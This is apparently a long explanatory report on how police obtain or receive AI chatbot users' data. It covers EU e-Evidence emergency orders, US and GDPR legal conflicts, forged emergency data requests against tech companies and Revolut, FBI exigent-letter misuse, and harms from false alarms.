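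An emergency is "an imminent threat to the life, physical integrity or safety of a person". A threat to critical infrastructure, such as a power network, also qualifies if damage to it would put people in that kind of danger.

As the last column shows, police can issue some orders in an emergency before a judge or prosecutor has approved them. They may do so only if they can't get approval in time and their own country's law would allow the same in a domestic case. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, the police must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

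### The eight hours in practice

The man's sister calls the German police at 11 p.m. The police know his name but not where he has gone or what he has told ChatGPT.

In an emergency, German police can order a user's phone number from OpenAI Ireland without prior approval if German law allows it. OpenAI Ireland must answer within eight hours, and the user's phone company may then be able to locate the handset.

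Police can get an IP address under the lighter rules only when they need it to identify someone. If they already know a missing suspect's name and want his latest IP address to find him, the address counts as traffic data, so they need a judge's approval and the crime must be serious enough. The emergency procedure therefore works better for identifying who made an anonymous threat than for finding a known suspect.

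The messages raise the same difficulty. In Germany, a private threat to kill carries at most two years in prison, so a judge couldn't order disclosure of the man's conversations based on that threat alone. In France, a written or repeated death threat carries up to three years, which just meets the threshold for such an order. If a French judge's order reached OpenAI Ireland at seven in the morning, the company would have to hand over the messages by three in the afternoon, two hours before the boss leaves work.

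According to the Regulation's preamble, authorities should issue orders only for a crime that "has already taken place". The man has already threatened his boss, but a missing teenager who wrote about suicide has committed no crime. To find her, police would have to send an emergency request, which the company could refuse. The German officers could also send an emergency request for the man's messages, because the Regulation leaves voluntary disclosure available. For many threats, voluntary disclosure may still be the only quick way to read a conversation.

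### When the other country can refuse

When authorities order traffic data or content, they must normally notify the country where the addressee is. That country has ten days to object, and the company waits for its answer before sending the data. The authorities need not give notice if they reasonably believe that the crime took place in their own country and that the user lives there. German authorities would therefore not have to notify Ireland when they order a company there to hand over a German resident's messages in a German case.

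If the suspect were a Spaniard on holiday in Berlin, the German authorities would have to notify Ireland. In an emergency, the company must still answer within eight hours, while Ireland has 96 hours to object. If Ireland objects, the German police must delete the messages or follow any conditions Ireland sets, but by then they may already have used the messages to find him.

A country that receives notice can refuse for four reasons:

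- Its law protects the data, for example as a lawyer's correspondence or under rules on press freedom.
- In exceptional cases, there is specific evidence that the order would cause a manifest breach of a fundamental right.
- A court has already tried the person for the same conduct.
- The conduct isn't a crime in the country that received the notice. This reason isn't available for crimes on a list annexed to the Regulation if they carry at least three years.

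The notice rule leaves out most people whose own government is investigating them, since they usually live in the country that issues the order. The company can object on their behalf only on narrow grounds. They can challenge the order in a court of the country that issued it, a right the British agreement with the United States doesn't give them. The authorities must tell them about the disclosure but can delay doing so to protect an investigation.

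A suspect can also ask for an order. A defendant who complains, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer does, that police have only half of a conversation could ask the authorities in an EU country to order the provider to disclose the chatbot's replies too.

Countries must be able to fine a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for ignoring an order. According to the preamble, they should be lenient towards very small companies that miss an emergency deadline because nobody was at work, as long as the companies send the data without undue delay.

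### Does the Regulation cover chatbots?

The Regulation covers email, messaging and internet phone services. It also covers other online services that let users communicate with each other, or that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component" of the service. It doesn't mention chatbots.

The preamble excludes services that let users communicate only with the provider, such as online legal and accounting advice. Chatbot users normally communicate only with the company's software, so a company could argue that a chatbot resembles an online adviser, which needs to keep notes but isn't a storage service.

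That argument is weak for ChatGPT as most people use it, because saved conversations and files are a large part of the product and it can use earlier chats in its answers. The preamble also defines processing broadly, as creating or altering data by computer, which is what a chatbot does with a prompt. Group chats, where several people write in one conversation, may also bring ChatGPT within the rules on communication between users.

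The case for coverage is weaker for temporary chats, although they also leave little data to disclose. A chatbot inside a messaging app or social network is easier to classify because the surrounding service is already covered.

The Regulation's test for which services it covers differs from the one in the Digital Services Act, whose Article 18 may require companies to report threats, so a court could decide that only one of the laws covers a particular chatbot. A company that thinks the Regulation doesn't cover its service can raise this when the authorities try to enforce an order. That process takes much longer than eight hours, and a company that loses may face a fine.

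When a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, the order normally goes to the business, because it decides how to use the customers' data. Authorities can send the order directly to the company that stores the conversations if they can't identify the business or if contacting it could harm the investigation.

### The first months

An order can reach a company only if the country where the company should have its addressee has passed the necessary law. Many countries missed the February 2026 deadline. In March, the European Commission began proceedings against 22 of them, including France and Ireland, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026).

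*EU e-Evidence Day One is approaching*, a Bird & Bird article published by Conventus Law, reports that by August eleven countries had passed their laws, including Germany, Italy, Sweden and Ireland. Six others had published drafts, and ten, including France, had shown no public progress. Noerr's *The E-Evidence Act* (2026) cites a Commission overview from 20 August that listed only three countries, including Germany, as implementing the rules. The two counts probably measure different things, since a country can pass a law before its authorities are ready to use it.

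Ireland's readiness to receive European orders matters for ChatGPT because its EU provider is in Dublin. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* reports that Ireland chose the Director of Criminal Justice International Cooperation as its central authority under a 2026 act. German police can therefore send orders to a company there. If France still has no equivalent law, they can't send one to Mistral in Paris, even in an emergency, and have to use the European Investigation Order. Conventus Law explains that the Regulation lets authorities approach another of a company's EU offices when the addressee misses an emergency deadline, but the Commission doesn't think this helps where a company has been unable to name an addressee.

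Companies already offering services in the EU had until 18 August to tell a national authority whom they had chosen to receive these orders. No AI provider appears to have announced its choice. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, OpenAI Ireland can no longer make police with a valid order from another EU country go through their governments, as OpenAI's January policy normally requires.

Authorities had begun to issue orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *How to Prepare for an EU Law Enforcement Request* (2026). In December, *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?* (Morgan, Guard and Rexin) reported only "indicators" that orders had started, and listed Finland and Slovakia among the countries whose authorities could issue them. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has opened a help desk that advises authorities on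 drafting orders.

There are no public figures on these orders yet. Countries must send their first statistics to the Commission by 31 March 2027, and the Commission's first annual report is due by the end of June 2028. The statistics must include the average time between issuing an order and receiving the data, with emergencies counted separately. These averages could provide the response times that OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for emergency requests.

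### When US law forbids the answer

Suppose a child has been kidnapped in Milan and the suspect has been asking a chatbot about places to hide. The chatbot is run by an American company with no European subsidiary but a representative in Dublin. An Italian judge orders the company to produce the suspect's account records and conversations. The certificate for the order arrives at noon, and the company has eight hours to produce the data.

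Under the Stored Communications Act, the company can send the account records immediately. If the Act covers chatbots, the company can't send the conversations, because Italy has no data-access agreement with the United States and the EU is still negotiating one. In *EU e-Evidence*, Judge-Raza (2026) warns American companies that a valid European order doesn't make the disclosure lawful in the United States.

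| What the company could do with the conversations | Under the EU Regulation | Under the SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Send them to the Italian police | Fulfills the order | Breaks the ban, and the suspect could sue |
| Send them to the FBI and ask it to forward them | Doesn't fulfill the order | Allowed, if the company honestly believes there is an emergency |
| Preserve them and object to the order | Allowed, and suspends the order during the review | Allowed, because nobody receives the data |
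| Ignore the order | Risks a fine | Allowed |

To object, the company has to explain which American law applies and why it forbids the disclosure. It can't object only because the data is in the United States. The Regulation allows ten days for the full objection, but a company that will miss a deadline must give its reasons before it passes. The safe reading is that the company must tell the Italian authorities about the conflict by eight that evening.

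If the Italian authorities want to maintain the order, they must ask an Italian court to review it. The court first decides whether American law forbids the disclosure, which would mean deciding whether the SCA covers a chatbot. It can ask the US authorities for information. If the laws conflict, the court weighs the interests behind the American law, each country's connection to the case, the seriousness of the crime and the consequences for the company.

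An Italian court would probably uphold this order, because the suspect, the child and the crime are all in Italy and the only American connection is the company. But the Regulation sets no deadline for the court, and the company wouldn't have to send the conversations until it rules. Eight hours is therefore not a realistic deadline for content that US law bars the company from disclosing.

If the court upheld the order, the company would still risk a fine in Europe for refusing to comply or a lawsuit in the United States for complying. The Regulation protects it from liability in EU countries if it complies in good faith, but can't protect it in the United States. The SCA gives companies a defense when they rely on a court order, but Congress probably didn't intend that to include an order from an Italian court.

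The company's best response is to split the data as it would for any foreign police force. It would send the account records to Milan and the relevant conversations to the FBI, preserve everything, and notify the Italian authorities of the conflict. If the FBI acts quickly, the police could have the messages that evening, and the Italian judge might no longer need to press the order.

The conflict could reach OpenAI's Irish company too, since, as Judge-Raza points out, an order can cover data that an American affiliate controls.

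### Warning police outside Europe

A European provider faces the reverse problem when it wants to warn police outside Europe. Suppose a man in Texas tells Mistral's chatbot that he will shoot a colleague tonight. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to how Mistral handles his message because the company is established in France.

Mistral needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to disclose the data. Protecting someone's life is one such basis. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company also has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security to the authorities in an individual case.

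Mistral also needs a ground for sending the data outside the EU. A company can normally rely on a Commission finding that the destination protects data adequately, but the findings for the United States and Canada cover businesses, not police. Mistral would have to use one of the exceptions in Article 49. The exception for protecting someone's life doesn't apply to the man in Texas because he is able to consent, and it wouldn't apply to the man with the knife for the same reason.

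The exception for important reasons of public interest is more promising. EU or national law must recognize the interest. Saving a life should qualify, since EU law can require companies to report threats to life. The exception should cover one urgent warning, but it would be a weaker basis for daily reports. A last exception, for the company's own compelling interests, requires the company to inform the user and the data protection regulator, so it is a poor choice for warning police about a man who may be armed.

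Mistral could instead call the French police, so the company itself would not transfer data abroad. A separate EU law on police data allows French officers to send the warning to Texas to protect someone's life or to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security, whether or not the man could consent. Mistral would then depend on the French police to act quickly, as an American company depends on the FBI.

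Article 48 of the GDPR applies when a foreign authority requests the data. If the colleague goes to the Texas police and they get a warrant and send it to Mistral, the warrant is not binding in the EU unless it rests on an international agreement such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published its final guidelines on Article 48 in June 2025. The guidelines cover any official request from a foreign authority, whatever the authority calls it, and require the company to satisfy both Article 6 and the rules on transfers.

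If no agreement provides those grounds, the Board accepts others only in exceptional cases, and the company must judge each case individually. An imminent shooting should qualify as exceptional. Mistral could therefore give the Texas police the man's message without treating the warrant as an order, on the same grounds it would use to warn them without being asked.

OpenAI Ireland could also report a threat through its American parent company. If a woman who lives in Dublin flew to Boston and told ChatGPT that she was about to attack her former husband there, the Irish company could pass her messages to the American one, which could report her to the FBI. If the two companies use the EU's standard contract for data transfers, its terms let the American company pass data on when this is necessary to protect anyone's life. The contract doesn't require that the woman be unable to consent.

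If the FBI asks the American company first, and that company asks its Irish subsidiary for the messages, the Board's guidelines still require the subsidiary to have both grounds.

### British orders to European companies

Britain is outside the EU system, so a British officer can't use a European production order to get data from Mistral. British law is written to apply to foreign companies that serve people in Britain, and it lets police demand account records to prevent death or injury as well as to investigate crime. As written, it covers the search for a missing teenager, which a European order can't be used for. But the GDPR limits the effect of such a demand in France unless an international agreement supports it, and Mistral would be safest treating the demand as an emergency request.

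## Forged emergency requests

A forged emergency request is a demand for user data from someone impersonating the police, often through a hacked police account. The employee who reads the request can't check the sender's identity in person. A message seeking a man with a knife could come from a police officer, from someone who wants to find the man and hurt him, or from a blackmailer who has invented the threat. Criminals have used forged requests to deceive Apple, Meta and, in 2026, the online bank Revolut.

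### Why impostors claim an emergency

An emergency request is easier to forge than a warrant because it rests on an officer's word that someone may die, rather than on a judge's order that a company can check with the court. OpenAI asks for a name, a phone number and an explanation, among other things, but a careful impostor can supply all of them.

According to Krebs on Security (2024), a cybersecurity news site, a company that refuses an emergency request may contribute to a death, while complying may give a customer's records to a criminal. An employee with a few minutes to decide will probably fear the death more, and impostors rely on this.

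No company can know every police force in the world. The United States alone has about 18,000 police jurisdictions, and an impostor needs access to only one police email account, according to Krebs on Security (2022). A reviewer in San Francisco may never have heard of the town a foreign request comes from.

Large companies also have little time for each request. Verizon, the US phone company, received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day. It provided records for roughly 90 percent of police demands of all kinds. OpenAI receives so few emergency requests that its staff could spend an hour checking each one.

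### The 2021 cases

In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to impostors in mid-2021. Hackers linked to the group Lapsus$ had used compromised police accounts to send forged emergency requests, and also deceived the chat service Discord. GigaLaw's *Tech Companies Duped Into Providing Personal Info in Fake Legal Requests* adds Google, Snap and Twitter to the list. That list comes from anonymous officials and industry investigators, but Google said it had uncovered a fraudulent request in 2021.

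The impostors got account records, which Bloomberg first reported that criminals had used for financial fraud. A month later, Bloomberg reported that some impostors had also used the data to pressure women and children into sending sexual images of themselves, according to Engadget's *Hackers are reportedly using emergency data requests to extort women and minors*. Account records can help with this kind of extortion because a stranger who knows a teenager's home address can make much more frightening threats.

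### A market in police accounts

By 2024, criminals were selling access to hacked government accounts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies dated 4 November, lists offers made on criminal forums since August 2023. One person charged $100 for lessons in forging emergency requests. Another claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Krebs on Security found a seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request.

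These were advertisements, and sellers of stolen goods exaggerate. The FBI wrote only that criminals were "likely" getting into American and foreign government accounts, and it did not name any company that had released data to them.

Kodex, which runs the website where police send requests to OpenAI, told Krebs on Security that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in a year and that 485 of them, about 30 percent, failed a second check. Some of the failed requests probably came from real officers who made mistakes or didn't reply. Kodex also suspended nearly 4,000 police users that year, only 460 of them American. That doesn't prove that foreign accounts are more often fake, because Kodex didn't say how many users it has in each region.

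The FBI describes only one example in detail, in which a criminal posted photos in March 2024 of a forged treaty request he had sent to PayPal. The request concerned a supposed child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code. PayPal refused it. A real treaty request normally reaches an American company as an order from an American court, so one that arrives directly from abroad is suspicious even if the paperwork looks convincing.

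### Prosecutions and attacks on portals

In 2025, a US court sentenced two members of a group called ViLE to prison, Sagar Steven Singh for 27 months and Nicholas Ceraolo for 25. According to the US Department of Justice, the group collected people's personal data and threatened to publish it online unless they paid. Its members got some of the data by sending social media companies forged police requests, often claiming that someone was about to die. Singh and Ceraolo also used a police officer's stolen password to enter a federal law enforcement portal. SecurityWeek's *Men Who Hacked Law Enforcement Database for Doxing Sentenced to Prison* lists the offenses as conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and aggravated identity theft.

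In September 2025, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters said it had gained access to the portal where police send requests to Google. Google confirmed that someone had created a fraudulent account there (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*). Google disabled the account and said that nobody had used it to make a request. The group therefore obtained no user data, but it had passed whatever check Google applied to new accounts.

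Some impostors need much less skill. EFF, a US digital rights group, describes a man who forged a search warrant using the name of an officer who didn't exist. He sent it from a free email account and left out a form that warrants in his state require. Verizon still gave him the address and call records of a woman he was stalking, and he went looking for her with a knife.

### The Revolut case

Revolut, a British online bank with more than 80 million customers, admitted in September 2026 that it had given customers' data to impostors who wrote from a genuine government email account (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). The data included passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and Bitcoin transactions. The impostors seem to have chosen wealthy customers, many of them in the cryptocurrency business.

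Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told parliament that Revolut had sent the data of 680 customers to an address linked to the prefecture of Reggio Calabria, the ministry's office in that province. The address was on Italy's certified email system, which people use for official correspondence. Nobody had used it before, according to *Revolut*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026) reports that the request passed the technical checks that confirm which domain an email comes from. Checking the sender's domain would therefore not have stopped it.

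Piantedosi said that Revolut could have spotted the fraud with minimal care, because the amount and type of data didn't fit the requesting office. Béatrice Cossa-Dumurgier, who runs Revolut in Western Europe, replied that the bank's own security had held and that government agencies are sometimes the weakest link. Kitson (2026) reports both positions in *Revolut compensates customers who have to apply for new identity documents*. Both are partly right, because Italy failed to protect the account, but a phone call to the prefecture would probably have exposed the fraud.

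The group says it exchanged messages with Revolut for several months, according to The Irish Times' *Hackers say they breached Italian state email to target Revolut ‘crypto whales’* (2026). If that is true, the bank had many chances to notice the forgery, and some of the requests were unlikely to have been emergencies.

The group posted some customers' data on Telegram. Euronews' *Revolut hack* (2026) reports a ransom demand of $3 million, while Cossa-Dumurgier said nobody had approached the bank for money. Both could be true if the group made its demand only in public. Revolut is paying for customers to replace their identity documents, and prosecutors in Reggio Calabria have opened an inquiry. The customers' safety is a more lasting worry, because kidnappers in France have targeted cryptocurrency owners and could use this data to find out who is rich and where they live.

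### Ways to check a request

The quickest check is to read the request carefully, which takes minutes. The FBI advises companies to look for altered signatures and logos, and for American legal language in a request from another country. This catches careless forgeries, but anyone can now ask a chatbot to draft a convincing legal letter. Careful reading can also put small foreign police forces at a disadvantage, because a genuine request in clumsy English may look more suspicious than a good forgery.

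Portals let companies do much of the checking before an emergency. An agency registers in advance, and an officer can then send a request within minutes. Kodex, a portal used by about 60 companies in 2024, pools information about the people who send requests, so it can stop an impostor caught by one company from trying another. It also gives a better rating to officials with a long record of valid requests.

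A criminal who takes over a real officer's account also gets the account's good rating, and Krebs on Security found people offering access to police accounts on Kodex. A small foreign force that has never dealt with the provider starts with no record, and it may have to register in the middle of the night and wait for someone to approve its account. Using a portal could easily delay such a force by several hours.

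Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, recommended in 2022 that companies call the agency back to confirm each request, according to Android Authority. The employee has to find the agency's number independently, because an impostor would put his own in the request, and then ask whether the officer sent it. With a large police force, this may take ten minutes, and it works even when a criminal controls the officer's email, since he is unlikely to control the switchboard as well. A small station may have no published number, nobody on duty at 3 a.m. or nobody who shares a language with the caller, so the provider might not get an answer until morning.

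The provider can also check a request with an authority that knows the country's police. The FBI urges companies to build a relationship with their local field office, which could ask a legal attaché abroad. An Interpol bureau or a round-the-clock contact point can find out whether a station exists and who commands it. This is probably the best check for a small foreign force, because its own national police can vouch for it. It is slow, perhaps taking one to several hours, because the provider can't use those police networks itself and nobody has promised to answer its questions quickly.

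Releasing account records before content does not delay the initial response, and it treats all police forces alike. But account records alone were enough to harm the 2021 victims, so the provider should also choose carefully which records to send first.

IP addresses and session times are a good first disclosure. Real police can use them to get an internet company to identify a household, while an impostor learns little more than a town unless he deceives the internet company too. The provider also doesn't need to send a user's name and home address to an officer who has already spoken to the user's family. This approach fails when officers can't find the danger without reading the messages.

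Checking a request after disclosing the data doesn't delay a genuine officer. An employee calls the police station the next day, when even a small station is likely to answer. If the request was forged, she can't get the data back, but she can warn the user and refuse further requests from that account. If Revolut had checked the first request this way, the group could not have kept going for months.

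The provider could also require a supervisor to confirm each request within 48 hours, much like the EU rule for urgent orders. Notifying users once the danger has passed is another way to audit requests, since they may be the only people who know there was never an emergency. These checks are meant to catch impostors and will rarely catch a real officer who lies.

Providers should also check preservation requests, even though these don't require them to hand over any data. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, warns that a criminal may start with a small request like this so that the company trusts him later.

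### A worked example with assumed rates

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 emergency requests from foreign police in a year, and 50 are forged. Its staff catch 30 of the forgeries by reading them carefully, but the other 20 would succeed. If the provider also called the agency named in each request before releasing data, it would catch 16 of those 20. The other four would still succeed because, for example, a tired duty officer confirms a request without checking.

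The calls also delay the 950 genuine requests. Assume that 855 agencies confirm within half an hour and that the other 95, all small stations, take eight hours to reach. Assume too that each hour of delay brings a 1 in 400 chance of a death or serious injury that an immediate answer would have prevented.

The provider could instead send only IP addresses and session times if nobody answers within an hour. Four of the 16 impostors would then receive these limited records, because they posed as stations that don't answer at night. For simplicity, assume that the limited records are enough for the real police.

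| | No call | Call and wait for an answer | Call, then send limited records after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors who get everything they asked for | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Impostors who get limited records | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total delay to genuine requests | 0 hours | 1,188 hours | 523 hours |
| Expected deaths or serious injuries from delay | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Waiting for an answer prevents 16 wrongful releases but leads to about three deaths or serious injuries. It is worthwhile only if more than about 19 percent of those releases would cause equally serious harm. In general, this threshold is *Gtr* / *Fd*, where *G* is the number of genuine requests, *t* the average delay in hours, *r* the chance of serious harm per hour, *F* the number of forgeries that staff miss on reading, and *d* the share of those that a call exposes. With the one-hour limit, the threshold falls to about 8 percent if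 an impostor could do no harm with the limited records.

The result depends heavily on how common forgeries are. The break-even share for the strict rule would fall from 19 percent to about 2 percent if 300 of the 1,000 requests were forged, which is close to the share that failed Kodex's second check.

Under the one-hour limit, about four-fifths of the delay comes from half-hour calls to agencies that answer. The provider can avoid most of the delay by having one employee call while another finds the account and prepares the data. If preparation takes half an hour, answered calls add no delay and unanswered calls add only half an hour each. The expected harm then falls to about one death or serious injury every eight years.

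### What an impostor could learn from a chatbot

A chat may explain why a customer went to a clinic, while a bank statement may show only that she paid. People discuss illnesses, debts and affairs with chatbots, sometimes over several years, and may describe friends and relatives without their consent. A blackmailer could keep using exposed chats against a customer, who can't replace them as she could a stolen passport. Governments may also want these chats. In August 2024, a seller in the FBI's notice advertised government email accounts for espionage. An agent could use one to pose as another country's police and seek an exile's conversations.

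If the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers chatbots, its ban on sending content to foreign police accidentally gives users some protection from people posing as those police. It doesn't protect them from someone posing as an American officer, and that seller's accounts included American ones. OpenAI's Irish company may also be able to send messages to police in other European countries, which makes careful checks more important there.

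A provider deceived by a forged request would probably have a good-faith defense under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), so a user whose chats were disclosed to a blackmailer might struggle to win compensation. The provider's main reason to pay for better checks would then be to protect its reputation.

No AI provider appears to have reported being deceived by a forged emergency request. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since journalists revealed that Apple and Meta had been deceived some nine months after it happened. But impostors have had few opportunities, because OpenAI and Anthropic receive few emergency requests. Both companies also answer subpoenas and warrants, which criminals also forge.

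A successful forgery would appear in the companies' transparency reports as an ordinary disclosure to the police. OpenAI and Anthropic could fix this by publishing how many requests they rejected as forged and how many they discovered were forged only after releasing data.

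## Misuse by genuine authorities and errors that harm users

A phone call to the police station can expose an impostor, but it does little against a real officer who invents an emergency, because the station will confirm that he sent the request. It also doesn't help when the provider itself has taken a user's joke seriously.

### The FBI's exigent letters

The best-documented misuse of emergency requests began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A phone company placed an analyst in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Agents gave him grand jury subpoenas at first, and later "exigent letters", which asked for records immediately and promised that a subpoena would follow.

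A unit at FBI headquarters adopted the practice in 2003, and three phone companies moved employees into its offices. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit had issued at least 722 of these letters by November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Most of the letters stated that prosecutors already had the subpoena requests. Usually nobody had sought a subpoena, and many of the letters did not concern an emergency.

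FBI agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on post-it notes. Company employees let them look at customers' records on screen, and sometimes drafted the exigent letters for agents to sign. One senior official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". In a leak investigation, the FBI put reporters' phone records in a database and kept them there for more than three years.

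Fine accepted that the unit was under great pressure and that agents used some of the records to assess very serious terrorist threats. He also credited the FBI with ending the letters in 2007, after his office's first report, and with deleting the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers. The need for speed doesn't explain the false claims, because US law already let phone companies release records in a real emergency, and an agent facing one only had to describe it.

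The letters became routine partly because company employees and agents worked side by side. OpenAI's direct contacts with Canadian police should make urgent reports faster, but a reviewer who speaks to the same officer every week may stop asking for reasons. A mandatory written explanation for each request would take a few minutes and leave a record to check.

### False emergencies in local police work

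*Written Testimony of Nathan Freed Wessler* (2016), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes court cases about local police. In Anderson, California, officers coerced a woman seeking a restraining order into saying that a man had held her for six hours, then sent his phone company an emergency request for his location. Police in Rochester, New York, already knew where their suspect was and wanted his phone data to strengthen their case. A Maryland officer admitted under oath that there had been no emergency when he asked for records.

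*Police Misrepresentations to T-Mobile Result in Suppression of Evidence in Rape Case*, a law firm's blog post, describes an emergency request about a man suspected of two rapes in two days. Police told T-Mobile that their analysts predicted he would "rape again tonight", and the company gave them his location and home address. Almost any reviewer would have done the same, because company employees can't see the police file and could hardly have spotted the misrepresentations.

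Some officers may also have private motives. Federal prosecutors charged a deputy marshal in Texas with misusing a law enforcement service to get phone locations and then lying about it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy U.S. Marshal Charged with Unlawfully Obtaining Cell Phone Location Information*.

These cases are a tiny fraction of all emergency requests, since AT&T and Verizon alone handled more than 81,000 in 2015. But a false claim is usually discovered only if prosecutors use the data and a defense lawyer questions the officer, so the true number could be much higher. Company figures don't show how many claims were false. Google denied 31 percent of emergency requests in the first half of 2015, but some of those were for data it didn't have.

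Courts have also upheld emergency requests. In a case published by FindLaw, a federal court held that an emergency justified an FBI agent's September 2019 request to Google and Verizon for about three days of a suspect's location data.

Wessler was testifying against a bill that would have forced phone companies to disclose locations in an emergency. He wanted companies to keep the right to refuse, as a check on unjustified requests. Supporters named the bill after Kelsey Smith, an 18-year-old who was abducted and killed in Kansas in 2007. Her phone company took about four days to release the data that led searchers to her body. She had probably died before the data could have helped, but a similar delay could be fatal to another victim. Companies that can refuse requests may also refuse legitimate ones, so they need staff who can decide within minutes.

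### When a government treats dissent as a danger

In some countries, police arrest people for insulting a religion, criticizing the president or having a same-sex relationship. An officer there could tell a provider that a mob is looking for a man accused of blasphemy and that police need his address to protect him. The claim might be true, and the police might still arrest him. The emergency exception in US law also covers danger to the user, and it does not depend on what the police plan to do after they find him.

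OpenAI responds to legal process only if the request is consistent with international human rights norms, but its emergency rule has no such condition. Staff can still refuse emergency requests because they judge each one individually. Applying the human rights condition to emergencies would give them a clear reason to refuse.

Automattic, which owns the social network Tumblr, is unusual in publishing examples of requests it refused. In the first half of 2024, it received eight requests from seven countries outside the United States and produced data for none, but it produced data for about 85 percent of the 111 American requests. Since the seven countries include Canada, Norway and Britain, the company was probably insisting on US legal process rather than judging how each government treats its critics.

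A provider can still refuse a foreign police force's request when it comes through the FBI. Automattic refused an FBI request on Argentina's behalf in a child abuse investigation because the only link between the suspect and the Tumblr account was a shared username.

A provider has much less control when it refers a user to foreign police through the FBI than when it answers a police request. It decides whether to report the user, but the FBI decides which government to tell. Interpol's ban on political and religious matters would not necessarily protect the user, because a threat to burn down a courthouse is an ordinary crime in any country. If a user who made such a threat also told the chatbot that he is gay or has left his religion, the police who receive the conversation may learn that too.

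The provider could reduce this danger by sending the FBI only the messages about the threat and asking which country will get them. The FBI could then pass on even less. Refusing ever to warn police in some countries would be worse, because a woman whose husband is planning to kill her needs protection wherever she lives. A better test for disclosure is whether the user has threatened physical violence.

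Even that test leaves hard cases. Automattic refused an FBI emergency request about a user who threatened to "kill Zionist", because the post named no specific target, time, place or means. It also refused one about a user who idolized the Columbine school shooters and expressed a possible desire to attack a school. This strictness protects people who write angry or ugly things without meaning to act. It also resembles the test OpenAI applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in 2025. The FBI could still seek legal process, and Automattic doesn't report what happened to either user.

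### Jokes, fiction and the wrong household

The South Korean man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters was, by his own account, joking. Police found the right person, saw no danger and left.

Nobody was hurt in this false alarm, and the press did not name the man. But police came to his home with a tactical unit on standby because of an angry outburst, and the FBI may still have a record of him as someone who made a bomb threat, which could matter if he ever applies for an American visa.

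Defenders of the visit can say that the officers couldn't know he was joking until they looked, and that a unit waiting nearby does little harm if it never goes in. That is reasonable for a threat received the same day, but after eight days the police had had time to check whether he had a record of violence or had bought chemicals, and then perhaps to send two officers in plain clothes. The public accounts don't mention whether they made such checks.

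Fiction is harder to recognize when police receive only the user's side of a conversation. In the case of Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, the file held his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). An officer who read the file thought the messages showed repeated rehearsal and planning, and the threats on his former girlfriend's phone supported that view.

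Suppose a novelist is writing a scene with a chatbot, each supplying one character's lines. She might write "I'll be in the car park at five, and I'm bringing the knife." The chatbot's replies would show that this is dialogue from chapter 12 of a novel. Leaving out the replies limits the disclosure, which is normally good for privacy, but the provider should include any that help police judge whether a threat is real.

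AI providers' reviewers may be short of time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages users send. A hurried reviewer can mistakenly report a novelist or overlook a killer, so hiring more reviewers should reduce both errors.

Police may also visit someone who wrote nothing. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that when OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might report users, critics warned of swatting, which means making a false report so that armed police go to someone else's home. In December 2017, a hoax caller in Los Angeles told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding hostages. Officers went to the address he gave and killed Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the dispute behind the call.

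A swatter could open a chatbot account in his victim's name and type threats until the provider reported them to the police. The IP address would normally lead to the swatter's connection or to a VPN, so a reviewer should compare it with the name and payment details. If they don't match, the provider should tell the police.

### Police visits to people in crisis

Some users who talk about violence are mentally ill or suicidal, and a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for them. In the *Washington Post*'s count of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of those killed had a known mental illness. In June 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick, Canada, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a visit to check on her well-being. He said she had come towards him with a knife.

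Most such visits end without violence, and nobody has published figures on visits that began with a chatbot company's report. The risk also depends heavily on the country. Police in Uttar Pradesh use Meta's suicide alerts to save lives, but in some other countries attempted suicide is still a crime, so a report could lead to prosecution.

OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to direct suicidal users to helplines and not automatically refer them to police, out of respect for their privacy, according to the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. This avoids dangerous police visits, but a helpline number is not much use to someone who has already taken an overdose. A provider could ask for an ambulance or a mental health team where a country has them and, if the user seems to be a danger only to himself, tell the police so.

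### When the provider is the target

In August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes the police report, which the *San Francisco Standard* obtained. The man sent the message on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. He told the newspaper he had been joking. Police had not arrested him by 4 September.

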